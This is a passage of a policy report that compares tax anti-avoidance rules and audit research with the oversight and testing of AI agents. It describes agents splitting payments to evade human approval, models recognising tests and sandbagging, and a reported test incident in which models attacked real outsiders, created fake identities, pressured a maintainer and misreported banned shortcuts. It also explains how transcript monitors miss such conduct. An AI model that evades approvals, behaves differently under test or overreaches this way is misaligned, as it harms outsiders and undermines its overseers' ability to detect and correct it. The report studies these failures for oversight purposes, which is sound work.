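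The latest major ruling is the Tenth Circuit's *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026). Liberty Global, a US telecommunications company, was going to make a $2.4 billion gain by selling a Belgian subsidiary to its own British parent. Under a 2017 reform, it could treat such a gain as a dividend and deduct it, but only up to the subsidiary's accumulated profits. Congress paired the deduction with a tax on foreign profits, but that tax applied only if the subsidiary had a US shareholder on the last day of its tax year.

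In December 2018 Liberty Global gave the subsidiary about $4.8 billion in extra paper profits by changing the debts and legal forms of companies in the group, then sold it before the year ended. Because the subsidiary had no US shareholder on the last day of the year, nobody owed tax on those profits, but they were large enough to let Liberty Global deduct its whole gain from the sale. Liberty Global sued for a refund of nearly $110 million.

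The Treasury had tried to close this gap in 2019 with a regulation that applied retroactively from the start of 2018. The trial court struck it down because the Treasury had skipped the required public consultation, so the government had to rely on the economic substance doctrine instead.

For the purposes of the appeal, the government did not dispute that Liberty Global had followed the wording of the law. Liberty Global admitted that the first three of its four steps had changed nothing meaningful and had no substantial non-tax purpose. It argued only that the doctrine was not relevant, because companies are free to choose their legal form and their mix of debt and shares, and its steps consisted of such choices. A similar argument had made section 260 ineffective in Australia.

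Two of the three judges rejected it. They treated all four steps as one transaction and held that the doctrine is relevant whenever a taxpayer uses the code mechanically to get a benefit that Congress did not intend. They reasoned that if an ordinary step made a scheme immune, advisers would put one in every scheme.

Judge Allison Eid dissented, in effect adopting the narrow reading of Gregory. In her view, the doctrine helps courts interpret words that depend on economic reality, such as "loss", "indebtedness" or "reorganization", but does not let them override provisions that Congress designed as pure formalities, such as a business's choice of tax classification.

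The Tenth Circuit refused in August 2026 to rehear the case, though three of its twelve judges wanted to. Eid, dissenting, pointed out that the US Tax Court had required a separate decision on relevance in 2025. The law firm Davis Polk, in *Divided 10th Circuit affirms District Court economic substance doctrine*, also sees tension between the two courts and finds little guidance in the new ruling. The scope of the American doctrine may still depend on which court hears a case, 91 years after Gregory.

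### The $80 million loss under two tests

In the trust scheme that opens this report, an American pays $20 million for an asset worth $20 million and deducts a foreigner's $80 million loss, saving $29.6 million in tax.

Suppose Canada had the same trust rules. The tax benefit would be easy to show, because an ordinary purchase would have given the American a basis of $20 million and no loss. The sub-trust and the power to take its property at will have no obvious use except to deliver the loss, so the scheme includes an avoidance transaction. On the third question, the government would argue that a trust takes over the investor's basis because nobody has sold the asset yet and the loss still has to reach the person who suffered it. The American could reply that Congress banned this trick for partnerships in 2004 but not for trusts, which suggests it accepted the trust version.

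Canadian courts have heard similar replies. In *Mathew v. Canada* (2005), an insolvent lender had moved mortgages with large unrealised losses into a partnership, and outside investors had bought into the partnership to deduct the losses. The government won. In *Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada* (2023), a failing drug research company had about $90 million in unused losses and other deductions. Canadian law stops a company from using old losses in a new business after someone else acquires control, so an investment firm, Matco, signed an agreement that gave it great influence over the company without a majority of the votes. The company became an investment business and claimed nearly $65 million of the old deductions. The Supreme Court of Canada held that Matco had obtained the "functional equivalent" of control and denied the deductions. The Canadian government would probably win the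 trust case too.

Under the American test, the taxpayer's position hardly changes if the trust sells the asset at once. A careful planner would wait a few months so that the taxpayer runs some risk and might make a profit, but section 7701(o) counts a possible profit only if it is substantial compared with the tax saved. An expected profit of $1 million would probably not be enough, as it is only about 3% of the $29.6 million tax saving. The scheme should also fail on Eid's narrower view, because "loss" is one of the words that depend on economic reality and this taxpayer has lost nothing. The penalty would be $5.9 million if the taxpayer had disclosed the scheme and $11.8 million if not.

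Both tests therefore give a clear answer, but only once someone has explained the scheme.

### How well the rules work

Tax agencies win most of the GAAR cases that reach the highest courts. The Supreme Court of Canada decided six GAAR appeals from 2005 to 2023, and the government won four. Mondaq's *Crown Wins GAAR Case in the Supreme Court of Canada* counts one of those wins, Copthorne, as the fourth such appeal to reach the court. One of the losses was *Alta Energy* in 2021, about a company that had moved its shares in a Canadian oil business to Luxembourg to benefit from a tax treaty. The majority found that Canada had knowingly agreed to generous terms, so using them did not defeat the treaty's purpose. A GAAR is weak where the underlying rule has an unclear purpose or was meant to be generous.

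Canada's government assessed $4.1 billion in tax under its general anti-avoidance rule from fiscal year 2016 to 2021, according to the law firm BLG in *Canada releases consultation paper to strengthen the General Anti-Avoidance Rule* (2022).

These numbers are a poor guide to a GAAR's overall effect. Agencies pick their strongest cases, which raises the win rate, and they cannot challenge schemes they have not noticed. The rule's main effect may be to discourage advisers from selling schemes at all, and no count includes those schemes. Comparing companies' tax rates before and after a country adopts a GAAR is also unreliable, because governments tend to introduce new penalties and reporting duties around the same time.

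The Department of Finance Canada called the country's existing rule "reasonably effective" in *Modernizing and Strengthening the General Anti-Avoidance Rule*, the paper that began its latest reform. Parliament still strengthened the rule in 2024. An arrangement can now count as avoidance if a tax benefit was one of its main purposes, whereas before it had to be the primary one. A serious lack of economic substance is now evidence of abuse. The government has three more years to reassess most cases, and abusive avoidance carries a penalty of 25% of the tax benefit unless the taxpayer disclosed the transaction on time.

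Business groups saw no need for these changes. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2023) complained that the government had not named any case that it had lost but should have won. The Tax Executives Institute (2023), which represents companies' in-house tax staff, said that any penalty should require serious fault. The Chamber's objection was reasonable for the new tests, but the argument for a penalty doesn't depend on the government having lost cases. Without a penalty, a taxpayer who loses mostly just pays the tax that was due anyway, with interest. Trying a scheme is then worthwhile even if it would probably fail in court, because the agency may never notice it.

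### The rule-of-law objection

Critics of GAARs object that people should be able to know what the law requires before they act. Under a GAAR, someone can follow every written rule and still learn years later that a court thinks they defeated the rules' purpose. Officials also gain power, since they choose whom to accuse. Eid wrote that the Liberty Global majority was "effectively handing the government a blank check", a phrase the U.S. Chamber of Commerce repeated when it asked the court to rehear the case. Eid also noted that Congress often wants people to act for tax reasons, for example by investing in clean energy, and a court that distrusts tax motives could undo such policies.

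Supporters reply that the written rules were never so certain. In *Defining Taxpayer Responsibility*, Judith Freedman, a professor of tax law at Oxford, examines the weight that critics place on certainty and still favours a general principle. Bloom, comparing Australia and the United Kingdom, argues that courts can be trusted to carry out what Parliament intended. The uncertainty also falls mostly on people who choose to go close to the limits of the law, so a family with a salary and a mortgage has no reason to worry about double reasonableness.

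Governments limit the harm to everyone else in three main ways. One is an advance ruling, in which a taxpayer describes a planned transaction and the agency says whether it would object. Canada offers these on its GAAR, but the IRS ordinarily refuses to rule on economic substance, which makes the American doctrine harder on taxpayers. Another is an outside panel like the British one, which makes it harder for officials to use the rule against people they merely dislike. The third is to restrict the rule to clear abuse, which lets some borderline schemes through. Together these seem adequate for tax, where the person at risk can usually afford advice and the worst outcome is a large bill.

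The safeguards on general anti-avoidance rules would work less well for AI agents. A taxpayer can list the steps of a planned deal, but a developer usually can't say in advance which steps its agent will take, so officials may have nothing specific to approve. A panel of outside experts may understand an agent's plan no better than the regulator does. Limiting the rule to clear abuse would protect the most opaque plans, because nobody could confidently call a plan abusive without understanding it.

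### A purpose rule for AI agents

Suppose a law requires a human to approve any payment above $10,000 by an AI agent. An agent that owes a supplier $50,000 sends six payments of about $8,300 without human review. A purpose rule would let a regulator treat the six payments as one, even if the legislature had never thought of splitting. The company that runs the agent would then have broken the law, just as if the agent had sent the whole sum at once without approval.

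Such a rule means regulators don't have to foresee a scheme, but they still have to recognise and prove it. In all the tax cases above, officials understood the scheme well enough to explain it to a judge. Liberty Global's plan went through sixteen versions, but its central trick can be explained in a paragraph. An AI agent might reach a forbidden result through thousands of decisions about prices, suppliers and timing, each of which looks sensible. A regulator could miss this even with the complete log, so a purpose rule does not close the analytic gap.

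A general anti-avoidance rule can work even when regulators are less capable than those they regulate, provided the forbidden result is easy to see. In Deans Knight, the central fact, that a new business was using an old company's losses, was visible without knowing how anyone had drafted the investment agreement. Similarly, if a law is meant to ensure that a human sees every large transfer, a regulator can add up what left the account and check what a human saw, without following the agent's reasoning. Purpose rules for AI will probably work best where the legislature states the purpose as a result officials can measure.

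Many AI laws don't do that. Judges in tax cases can draw on decades of legislation and case law to work out what a provision was for, and they still disagree. AI laws are new, and some are compromises between people who wanted different things. A developer could argue, as Alta Energy did, that the gap it used was part of the bargain.

The remedy is also less useful against AI agents. Cancelling a tax benefit puts the government roughly where it would have been, even if that takes years. The appeal over the 2018 Liberty Global sale ended in 2026. If an agent has deleted records, leaked private data or helped someone attack a computer network, a court cannot undo it eight years later. The closest equivalent to cancelling the benefit may be an order to delete a model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has used such orders. In 2021 it required the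 photo app company Everalbum to delete face recognition models it had built with users' photos. Such an order is only useful if the company has not yet released the model for public download.

### Evidence of purpose

Human avoiders often write down what they are doing. Liberty Global and its advisers code-named their plan Project Soy and, in their own documents, called the gap it exploited a "last day of year rule/mismatch". The judges quoted these records, along with the company's admissions. Microsoft's internal memos have played a similar part in a dispute over where its profits belong.

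However, people learn from such rulings. Two weeks after the decision, *Documenting Business Purpose After IRS' 10th Circ. Win* (Federico and Marshall, 2026) advised companies on which records to keep. Some of those records will be honest, but judges will find it difficult to distinguish them from records that exist because a lawyer knew a judge might read them.

Tax law doesn't rely only on what people wrote. The court in Gregory set motive aside and looked at what had happened, including the use of a company that existed for six days and did nothing outside the disputed transaction. An outsider can also check most of the eight factors in Australia's Part IVA, such as timing and changes in people's finances. The same approach would suit AI agents because regulators wouldn't have to decide whether an agent has purposes. They could ask whether the agent took extra steps that only made sense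 as a way around a rule. Six payments to one supplier on the same afternoon, each a little below the limit, would be strong evidence that it did.

Regulators of AI agents could also gather evidence that tax courts have never had. In Copthorne, the judges had to imagine what the companies would have done without the tax benefit. A regulator could run a copy of the agent on the same task many times and change only the rule. If the limit moves from $10,000 to $5,000 and the payments shrink to $4,800, the limit is causing the splitting. If the agent still sends six payments of $8,300, there was probably another reason, such as the supplier's own invoices. The reruns need the same version of the model and a realistic copy of its surroundings, which only the developer or deployer may have. A model may also detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently.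 Even if the reruns show that the rule influenced the agent, the regulator would still have to decide whether the result defeated the rule's purpose.

An agent's closest equivalent to a memo is its written reasoning, the text that many models produce while working on a task. This can be good evidence against a company. If an agent writes that smaller payments will avoid the approval step and then sends them, a court needs little more evidence. The reasoning is much weaker as a defence, because models often leave out considerations that influenced what they did. Harmless reasoning should therefore not clear a company when the agent's actions suggest avoidance.

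Using an agent's written reasoning in court could also make that reasoning less reliable. If regulators punish companies for what their agents write, developers have a reason to train agents to write harmless-sounding explanations, just as companies have a reason to file memos about business purpose. The agent might then behave as before, and the regulator would have lost a useful source of evidence. Regulators could reduce this risk by basing liability on what the agent did and using its reasoning mainly to find cases worth investigating.

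Legislators must also decide whose purpose counts. The developer may have trained the agent only to finish tasks quickly, and the deployer may have asked it only to pay suppliers. If neither wanted to get around the approval rule, the agent's conduct would pass a test based on human intent, even though it had defeated the rule. A legislature could drop the intent requirement and ask only whether the result defeated the rule's purpose, but this would sometimes catch companies that had not been careless. A fair compromise might be to make the company reverse the effect in every case, and to add a penalty only if it had ignored warnings or failed to take reasonable precautions. The American penalty for undisclosed transactions suggests also reducing the penalty if the company reported the problem itself.

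### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The United States is already applying one broad standard, consumer protection law, to AI companies. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of that law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other AI companies, according to Axios. Anthropic has said that the investigation could lead to significant costs and change how it designs its models.

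The FTC is applying to AI its power over "unfair or deceptive" practices, which Congress gave it in 1938, before AI existed. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Neither test requires proof of intent to deceive or harm, so the FTC doesn't have to establish what a model or its developer was trying to do.

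Deception is probably the easier case for an agency that is behind technically. Its staff don't need to understand the model to compare what a company told the public about its safeguards with what its employees wrote to each other. Unfairness is harder, because the FTC would have to show that a company's agents were likely to injure consumers and weigh that injury against the benefits. If the agency cannot tell how an agent will behave, it will have trouble estimating either one. Perversely, a company that promises little about safety gives the FTC less to work with in a deception case.

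The history of this power resembles that of section 260. In the late 1970s the FTC tried to use it to restrict television advertising to children. Congress responded by limiting the agency's authority, and in 1994 it wrote the three-part definition of unfairness into law. The FTC also generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of the broad standard. It has to obtain an order first and can seek fines if the company breaks it. This protects companies that could not have known what the standard required, but it also often lets a developer try something once with little penalty, as a Canadian taxpayer could before 2024.

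## Audits and the avoidance they miss

Officials can apply a purpose rule only to schemes they have noticed, and audits are one of the main ways they notice them. Tax agencies also audit taxpayers at random to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and who owes it, which helps them decide where to send their other auditors. Both uses assume that auditors usually find any schemes or unpaid tax in the cases they examine. Research on the richest Americans suggests that auditors often miss them, and tests of AI models have a similar weakness.

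### When evasion pays

The economists Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo published the standard model of tax evasion in 1972. In its simplest form, a taxpayer can either pay some tax or leave it off the return. Let p be the chance that the agency finds out, and f the penalty as a fraction of the evaded tax. Someone who evades $1 keeps it with probability 1 − p. With probability p, they have to pay the dollar after all, plus a penalty of f. The expected gain is:

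(1 − p) − pf = 1 − p(1 + f)

A risk-neutral taxpayer, who cares only about the average outcome, evades if p(1 + f) is below 1, where p is the chance of detection and f is the penalty as a share of the tax evaded. At the US civil fraud penalty of 75%, evasion is profitable on average unless the chance of detection is above 57%.

No large tax agency audits close to that many people, so the model seems to predict that nearly everyone will cheat, but most people don't. Some are honest or dislike risk, and employers and banks report most wages and interest to the agency, so p is close to 1 for that income even without an audit. The model fits better for income that nobody else reports.

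The model also suggests that an agency can reduce evasion with more audits or larger penalties. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) explains why more audits may not deter wealthy people. In its extension of the model, a taxpayer can pay a fixed cost F, perhaps for a shell company and a foreign bank account, to lower the chance of detection from p to q.

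Suppose that f is 0.75, q is 0.02 and F is $50,000. If p is 0.17, concealment saves (0.17 − 0.02) × 1.75, or about 26 cents, in expected tax and penalties on each dollar evaded, so it is worth the cost once the evaded tax passes about $190,000. If more audits raise p to 0.60, open evasion loses money on average, because 0.60 × 1.75 is more than 1. But concealed evasion still gains an expected 96.5 cents on the dollar before the $50,000 cost, so it beats paying the tax for anyone evading more than about $52,000.

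The table shows what three taxpayers would do, and how much the agency would collect from each on average, including penalties.

| Tax at stake | Best choice, p = 0.17 | Agency collects | Best choice, p = 0.60 | Agency collects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | Evade openly | $8,925 | Pay | $30,000 |
| $100,000 | Evade openly | $29,750 | Conceal | $3,500 |
| $300,000 | Conceal | $10,500 | Conceal | $10,500 |

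The extra audits work on the taxpayer with $30,000 at stake and make no difference to the one with $300,000. The taxpayer with $100,000 at stake starts concealing, and the agency collects almost 90% less from that person than before.

These numbers are illustrative and based on the assumption that the extra audits are no better at finding concealed income. If q rose in proportion to p, to about 7%, concealment would still pay above roughly $57,000. To change the result much, the agency has to raise q itself, with auditors who can trace foreign accounts or analyze a complicated business. Guyton and colleagues point out that even this could push some people towards better concealment.

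Their version of the model allows for taxpayers who dislike risk. They prove that concealment is worth its cost above some level of income, provided that the share of income people want to evade doesn't approach zero as they get richer. The same reasoning applies to avoidance, where F is the lawyers' fees and q is the chance that the agency audits the taxpayer and then wins in court.

Concealment raises the cost of recovering each dollar from the rich, so an agency trying to raise the most revenue from a fixed budget will audit fewer of them. Under some conditions, it will audit more people on low incomes instead.

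### What the random audits found

The IRS's National Research Program audits a random sample of individual tax returns and includes extra high earners to make the results for them reliable. Guyton and colleagues used 105,167 of these audits, for tax years 2006 to 2013. They count whatever adjustments the auditor recommended as "evasion", including honest mistakes and some positions a taxpayer could defend.

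Auditors found that people across most of the income distribution had failed to report 4% to 5% of their true income. The rate fell steeply within the top 0.1%, to 0.6% in the top 0.01%. These rates include only what auditors detected, so the low rate at the top may not mean that the highest earners were more honest.

The IRS's targeted audits, for which it picks returns it expects to be wrong, suggest otherwise. From 2007 to 2013 it audited 17% of the top 0.01% this way each year, and the auditors recommended an average of $967 million a year in extra tax. Even if everyone else in the group had been honest, that would be 1.2% of the tax the group owed. The random audits implied less than 0.05%, although they were supposed to represent the whole group.

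### What the auditors had missed

In 2008 the US government began a crackdown on hidden foreign accounts. It took legal action against foreign banks, which handed over records of their American customers. From 2009 it also let people avoid criminal prosecution by coming forward and paying penalties, and tens of thousands did so. Others simply began filing the form Americans must use to declare foreign accounts, and most of them had probably been evading tax until then.

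Guyton and colleagues could then check whether the IRS had randomly audited any of these people while their accounts were still secret. It had audited 187 of those who first declared an account in a tax haven between 2009 and 2011. Auditors had flagged an undeclared account in fewer than five of those cases.

Auditors only began checking specifically for undeclared accounts with tax year 2009, so for most of the 187, nobody had been looking. But of the 41 people audited once those checks began, auditors again flagged fewer than five. The list may also make auditors look worse than they were, because anyone they caught would have declared the account and dropped off it. The researchers therefore looked at the whole random sample too. Auditors had found undeclared accounts at a tiny rate, whereas nearly 7% of the top 0.01% later turned up on the lists of people who had disclosed one.

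The other large omission was business income. Partnerships and S corporations, a common type of private company in the United States, pay no corporate income tax. Instead, their owners report the profits on their own tax returns, and these profits make up almost half of the income that the highest earners report. When auditors examined an owner, they rarely examined the business's return, so they could not tell whether the business had understated its profit. They found less than 5% of this income missing.

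The IRS had also audited 4,515 S corporations directly for tax years 2003 and 2004, and found that about 20% of their income was unreported. Even those audits may have understated underreporting by corporations with the richest owners. Auditors found only about 5% of income unreported at large S corporations owned by someone in the top 0.1%. Yet high-income owners of large S corporations were especially likely to use a scheme in which a business deducts "insurance" premiums that it pays to an offshore company with the same owner.

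### How large the correction should be

Nobody has a random sample of tax returns in which auditors found all the unreported income, so Guyton and colleagues used three sets of assumptions to add the income that auditors missed. Their estimates of Americans' wealth in tax havens in 2007, for example, range from $750 billion to $1.5 trillion.

| | Audits alone | Low | Benchmark | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
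| Top 1%'s share of all unreported income | 11.4% | 20.7% | 33.0% | 44.2% |
| Share of the top 1%'s own income that is unreported | 2.3% | 5.6% | 9.2% | 14.9% |

The correction raises the top 1%'s share of unreported income by 9 to 33 percentage points. It raises total unreported income by only 11% to 29%, so the audits measured unreported income fairly well for the country as a whole but poorly for the top 1%.

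The main dispute about these estimates is over a different adjustment, for differences between auditors. The IRS estimates that its most thorough auditors find about three times as much as an average one, so it scales up its official figures as if those auditors had done every audit. In an earlier version of the study, Guyton et al. (2021) made the same adjustment, mostly by multiplying what each auditor had found by about 3.4, and concluded that more than 20% of the top 1%'s income was unreported.

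The economists Gerald Auten and David Splinter objected that this method has an "inherent upward bias" at the top of the income distribution. If an audit detected a lot of evasion, the auditor was probably thorough and left little to find. Multiplying the detected amount by 3.4 then adds evasion that didn't happen, which also moves the taxpayer up the income ranking.

Reck, Risch and Zucman, who co-wrote the study, accept this point in *Response to a Comment by Auten and Splinter* (2021) but describe an opposite error. Suppose that a tenth of auditors find all evasion and the rest find a fifth of it. Together they find 28%, so the average multiplier is about 3.6. The correct multiplier is 1 for people whose auditor found everything and 5 for everyone else, so the average is too high for the first group and too low for the second. On balance, this could raise or lower estimated evasion in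 the top 1%. When the three applied Auten and Splinter's method to the audit data, however, the estimate fell, and they conceded that their own method may have been biased upward for that group.

The 2025 version reports ranges and treats the scaling separately. With both adjustments, its benchmark estimate is that the top 1% fail to report 17.1% of their income, down from the 2021 figure. Changing only the assumptions about scaling moves the rate for the top 0.1% by about 10 percentage points.

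The critics were right that the first estimate was too confident, but according to Reck and colleagues, the critics never disputed that random audits miss a great deal of offshore and business income. Marginal Revolution's *The Piketty-Saez-Zucman response to Auten and Splinter* (2023) quotes a later argument about income inequality, in which Auten and Splinter defend their estimates as consistent with audit data. That defence is weak if the disagreement is about the income that audits miss.

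### Reading a clean result

The result of an audit depends on the auditor as well as the taxpayer. Suppose that 7% of a group have hidden accounts, and that auditors find 2% of such accounts and never accuse an innocent person. After a clean audit, the chance that a member of the group has a hidden account is still 6.9%. If the auditors found 90% of hidden accounts, a clean audit would reduce the chance to about 0.7%. Without an estimate of how much auditors miss, nobody can tell how much a clean audit reduces the chance of a hidden account.

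The error is also largest for the most capable people, because they can best afford concealment. This can reverse a ranking, as it probably did for the top 0.01%. The error can also affect later audits, because the IRS uses its random audits to decide which other returns look suspicious. If those audits make rich people with complicated businesses look honest, the agency will tend to audit other people instead.

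A positive finding is more reliable than a negative one. Auditors sometimes get the law wrong, but if they find an undeclared account, it exists. The amount of avoidance they find is therefore roughly a minimum for the total.

### Tests that AI models can recognise

Before releasing a model, developers and some governments test what it can do and how it behaves. The closest parallel to a taxpayer's concealment is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use. O'Brien writes in *Evaluation Awareness* that OpenAI, Anthropic and the testing organisation Apollo Research have shown that leading models can do this reliably. A model that recognises a test might hide dangerous abilities by underperforming, or act more cooperatively than it otherwise would.

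In the tax model, F is what a rich person pays an adviser. For an AI model, F is close to zero, because recognising a test takes much the same skills as its ordinary work. F will therefore probably fall as models improve, and concealment won't be limited to a small group of the most capable models.

A model does not need to intend any deception either. If a developer trains a model until it stops misbehaving in a set of tests, the training rewards good behaviour in general, but it also rewards good behaviour that depends on noticing the test. Adding more tests of the same kind is like the agency raising p while leaving q unchanged.

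Anthropic's experience with Claude Mythos Preview shows how much pre-release tests can miss. In the system card, the test report a developer publishes with a model, Anthropic called Mythos Preview its "best-aligned model" to date, meaning the one that most reliably acts as intended. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that the company also thought the model probably posed a greater misalignment risk than any earlier release. Anthropic had reviewed the model for 24 hours before letting it work widely as an agent inside the company, but long tasks on a network are hard to reproduce in a day. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour appeared only after the review, when staff were using the model and the company was monitoring it.

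### The UK AI Security Institute incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a more serious surprise in July 2026. It was measuring how well seven models could solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. To test the limits of their ability, AISI gave them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* found that agents acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that those 17 came from nine of the model's 43 runs. In the worst case, the agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting the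 code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

The test did not reveal any of this, because it measured whether a model could solve the challenge, and nobody was watching in real time for attacks on outsiders. The behaviour began on July 25. On July 28 AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and stopped everything within an hour. As with the early offshore cases, the evidence was available but the testers were not looking for it.

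The incident does not show how often such behaviour happens in ordinary use, because the filters were off and, in some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But some agents broke out of the permitted scope even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

AISI then ran a specialised investigation, reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers rebuilt the situation with simulated tools, so that nothing could reach the real internet. Agents on long tasks work partly from a summary of what they have done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about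 the situation.

With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this part of the study frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would cause real harm. A tester who relied on interviews would have thought these models much safer than they were. Interviews after the event seem no better. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that in another set of AISI tests, five leading models all took banned shortcuts, and called it wrong less than half the time when testers asked them about it.

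Of the seven, only Claude Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, did not attack. This could be a success for Anthropic's training, but Järviniemi and colleagues think the improvement may be partly because the model more often reasoned that someone might be testing it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation matters more. The two explanations imply very different behaviour outside a test, and a test that the model recognises cannot distinguish between them.

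The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. AISI did get informative results from a separate simulated test before the model's release, a set of hacking exercises in which it could attack outsiders. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that it attacked more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

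Järviniemi and colleagues advise against dismissing that result on the grounds that a model may attack freely if it knows nobody is real, because Mythos 5 had also claimed that its targets were simulated when they were real. Bad behaviour in a simulation is therefore a warning even if the model recognised the simulation, but good behaviour is then only weak evidence of safety. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, an earlier AISI study by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research. The same caution applies to that finding, because two of the four models often refused to take part, and a model that refuses the work has no opportunity to sabotage it.

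### What could play the part of the offshore crackdown

Guyton and colleagues could estimate how much auditors missed only because the crackdown revealed hidden accounts independently of the audits. To do the same for AI, researchers need cases of misconduct that they learned about outside of testing, to compare with earlier test results for the same models.

Stored transcripts are one source of evidence for audits. After OpenAI disclosed a security incident in July 2026, AISI and Anthropic both searched their old records. AISI had scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past tests for similar behaviour by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had broken into other organisations' real systems during tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment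 of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January. Staff came across the set while preparing files for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

The fourth case came to light because an outsider was going to see the files, which is some evidence that outside review helps even before the reviewer has read anything. But Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that a simpler scan had flagged. If Claude tends to overlook some kind of misconduct, a wider search by Claude will overlook more of it. Järviniemi and colleagues describe one way this could happen. A model may justify an attack in its reasoning with bad arguments, such as that the victim isn't real, and a monitor that reads this reasoning may accept them.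 The banks' files were more useful to the IRS because the taxpayers had not written them. The nearest equivalents for AI are records outside the control of the agent and its developer, such as those of the networks and websites the agent used.

Researchers could also create cases by training a model to misbehave in a particular way, giving it to testers who don't know what is wrong with it, and counting how often they find the fault. A regulator could then consider every clean result alongside that detection rate. The rate would overstate how well testers find real faults, though, because researchers can only plant faults they have thought of.

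Unlike the IRS, which could not go back to 2007 and audit a taxpayer's return again with better methods, AI testers can retest an old model if its developer has kept it. If a method from 2028 finds serious faults in models that passed in 2026, the difference directly measures what the 2026 tests missed. For this to work, regulators would have to require developers to keep both the models and the transcripts.

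This would still leave the analytic gap open. The IRS's failures came mostly from a lack of information and capacity. Once a bank had handed over its records, any auditor could see that an account was undeclared. The AISI incident was similar, since staff recognised the attack soon after they began reading. Harm by an AI agent may be much harder to recognise, even with every record available.

Waiting for a crackdown is also riskier with AI than with tax, because an agent's damage may be permanent and the records may get worse. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. If so, transcripts from 2026 models may be easier to understand than transcripts from later ones, which is a good reason to start measuring now what the tests miss.

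## Reports from third parties

Audits are slow and expensive because an official has to look for the facts. Tax agencies get many of the same facts more cheaply through third-party reporting, in which the law requires someone other than the taxpayer, such as an employer or bank, to report the taxpayer's income to the agency. This can narrow the information gap even if nobody at the agency is as clever as the taxpayer.

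### How matching works

Suppose a bank pays a customer $2,000 in interest. After the end of the year it sends the IRS a form with the amount and the customer's taxpayer number, and gives the customer a copy. When the customer's return arrives, a computer finds every form with that number and compares the total with the interest on the return. If the return lists only $500, the agency can send a letter asking about the other $1,500 without anyone having to understand the customer's finances.

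The United States and many other countries also require employers to withhold tax from each wage payment and send it to the tax agency. A worker who wants to pay less then has to claim money back, which is harder than not reporting income.

Matching tax returns against third-party reports works mainly by raising the chance of detection. In the simple model of evasion, if that chance rises from 10% to 95%, the penalty needed to deter evasion falls from nine times the tax evaded to just over 5% of it.

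Documents also reveal income that trained auditors overlook. In 1976 the IRS ran its last set of random audits in which auditors worked without third-party documents, and it later compared their findings with the documents. According to *Estimation of the Underreporting Tax Gap for Tax Years 2014–2016* (Risler, Fieman and colleagues, 2022), the auditors missed $2.28 of documented but unreported income for every dollar they found, which means they found about 30% of it.

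### Evidence from Denmark and the United States

In the best-known test, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax agency thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The next year it sent randomly chosen people in both groups letters threatening an audit.

The auditors found that people had left out well under 1% of the income that third parties reported, but roughly 40% of the income that no third party reported. Overall evasion was low because third parties report most Danish income. Past audits and threatening letters made people declare more of the income that no third party reported, but had no effect on the rest, presumably because there was so little evasion to deter.

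The experiment randomised audits and letters, but not third-party reporting. Some of the difference may therefore come from the kind of people who earn self-reported income, since someone who wants to hide money may choose to work for cash.

The IRS finds a similar pattern. The table gives its estimates of the share of each kind of income that people fail to report, after subtracting income they over-report and adding an allowance for what auditors missed.

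| Third-party reporting | Main examples | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial, with withholding | Wages | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Substantial, no withholding | Interest, dividends, pensions | 7% | 5% | 6% |
| Some | Partnership profits, capital gains | 19% | 17% | 15% |
| Little or none | Sole traders, farms, rent | 63% | 55% | 55% |

In 2014–2016, individuals under-reported $278 billion a year in income tax. Income with little or no third-party reporting accounted for $126 billion of that, and wages accounted for $7 billion.

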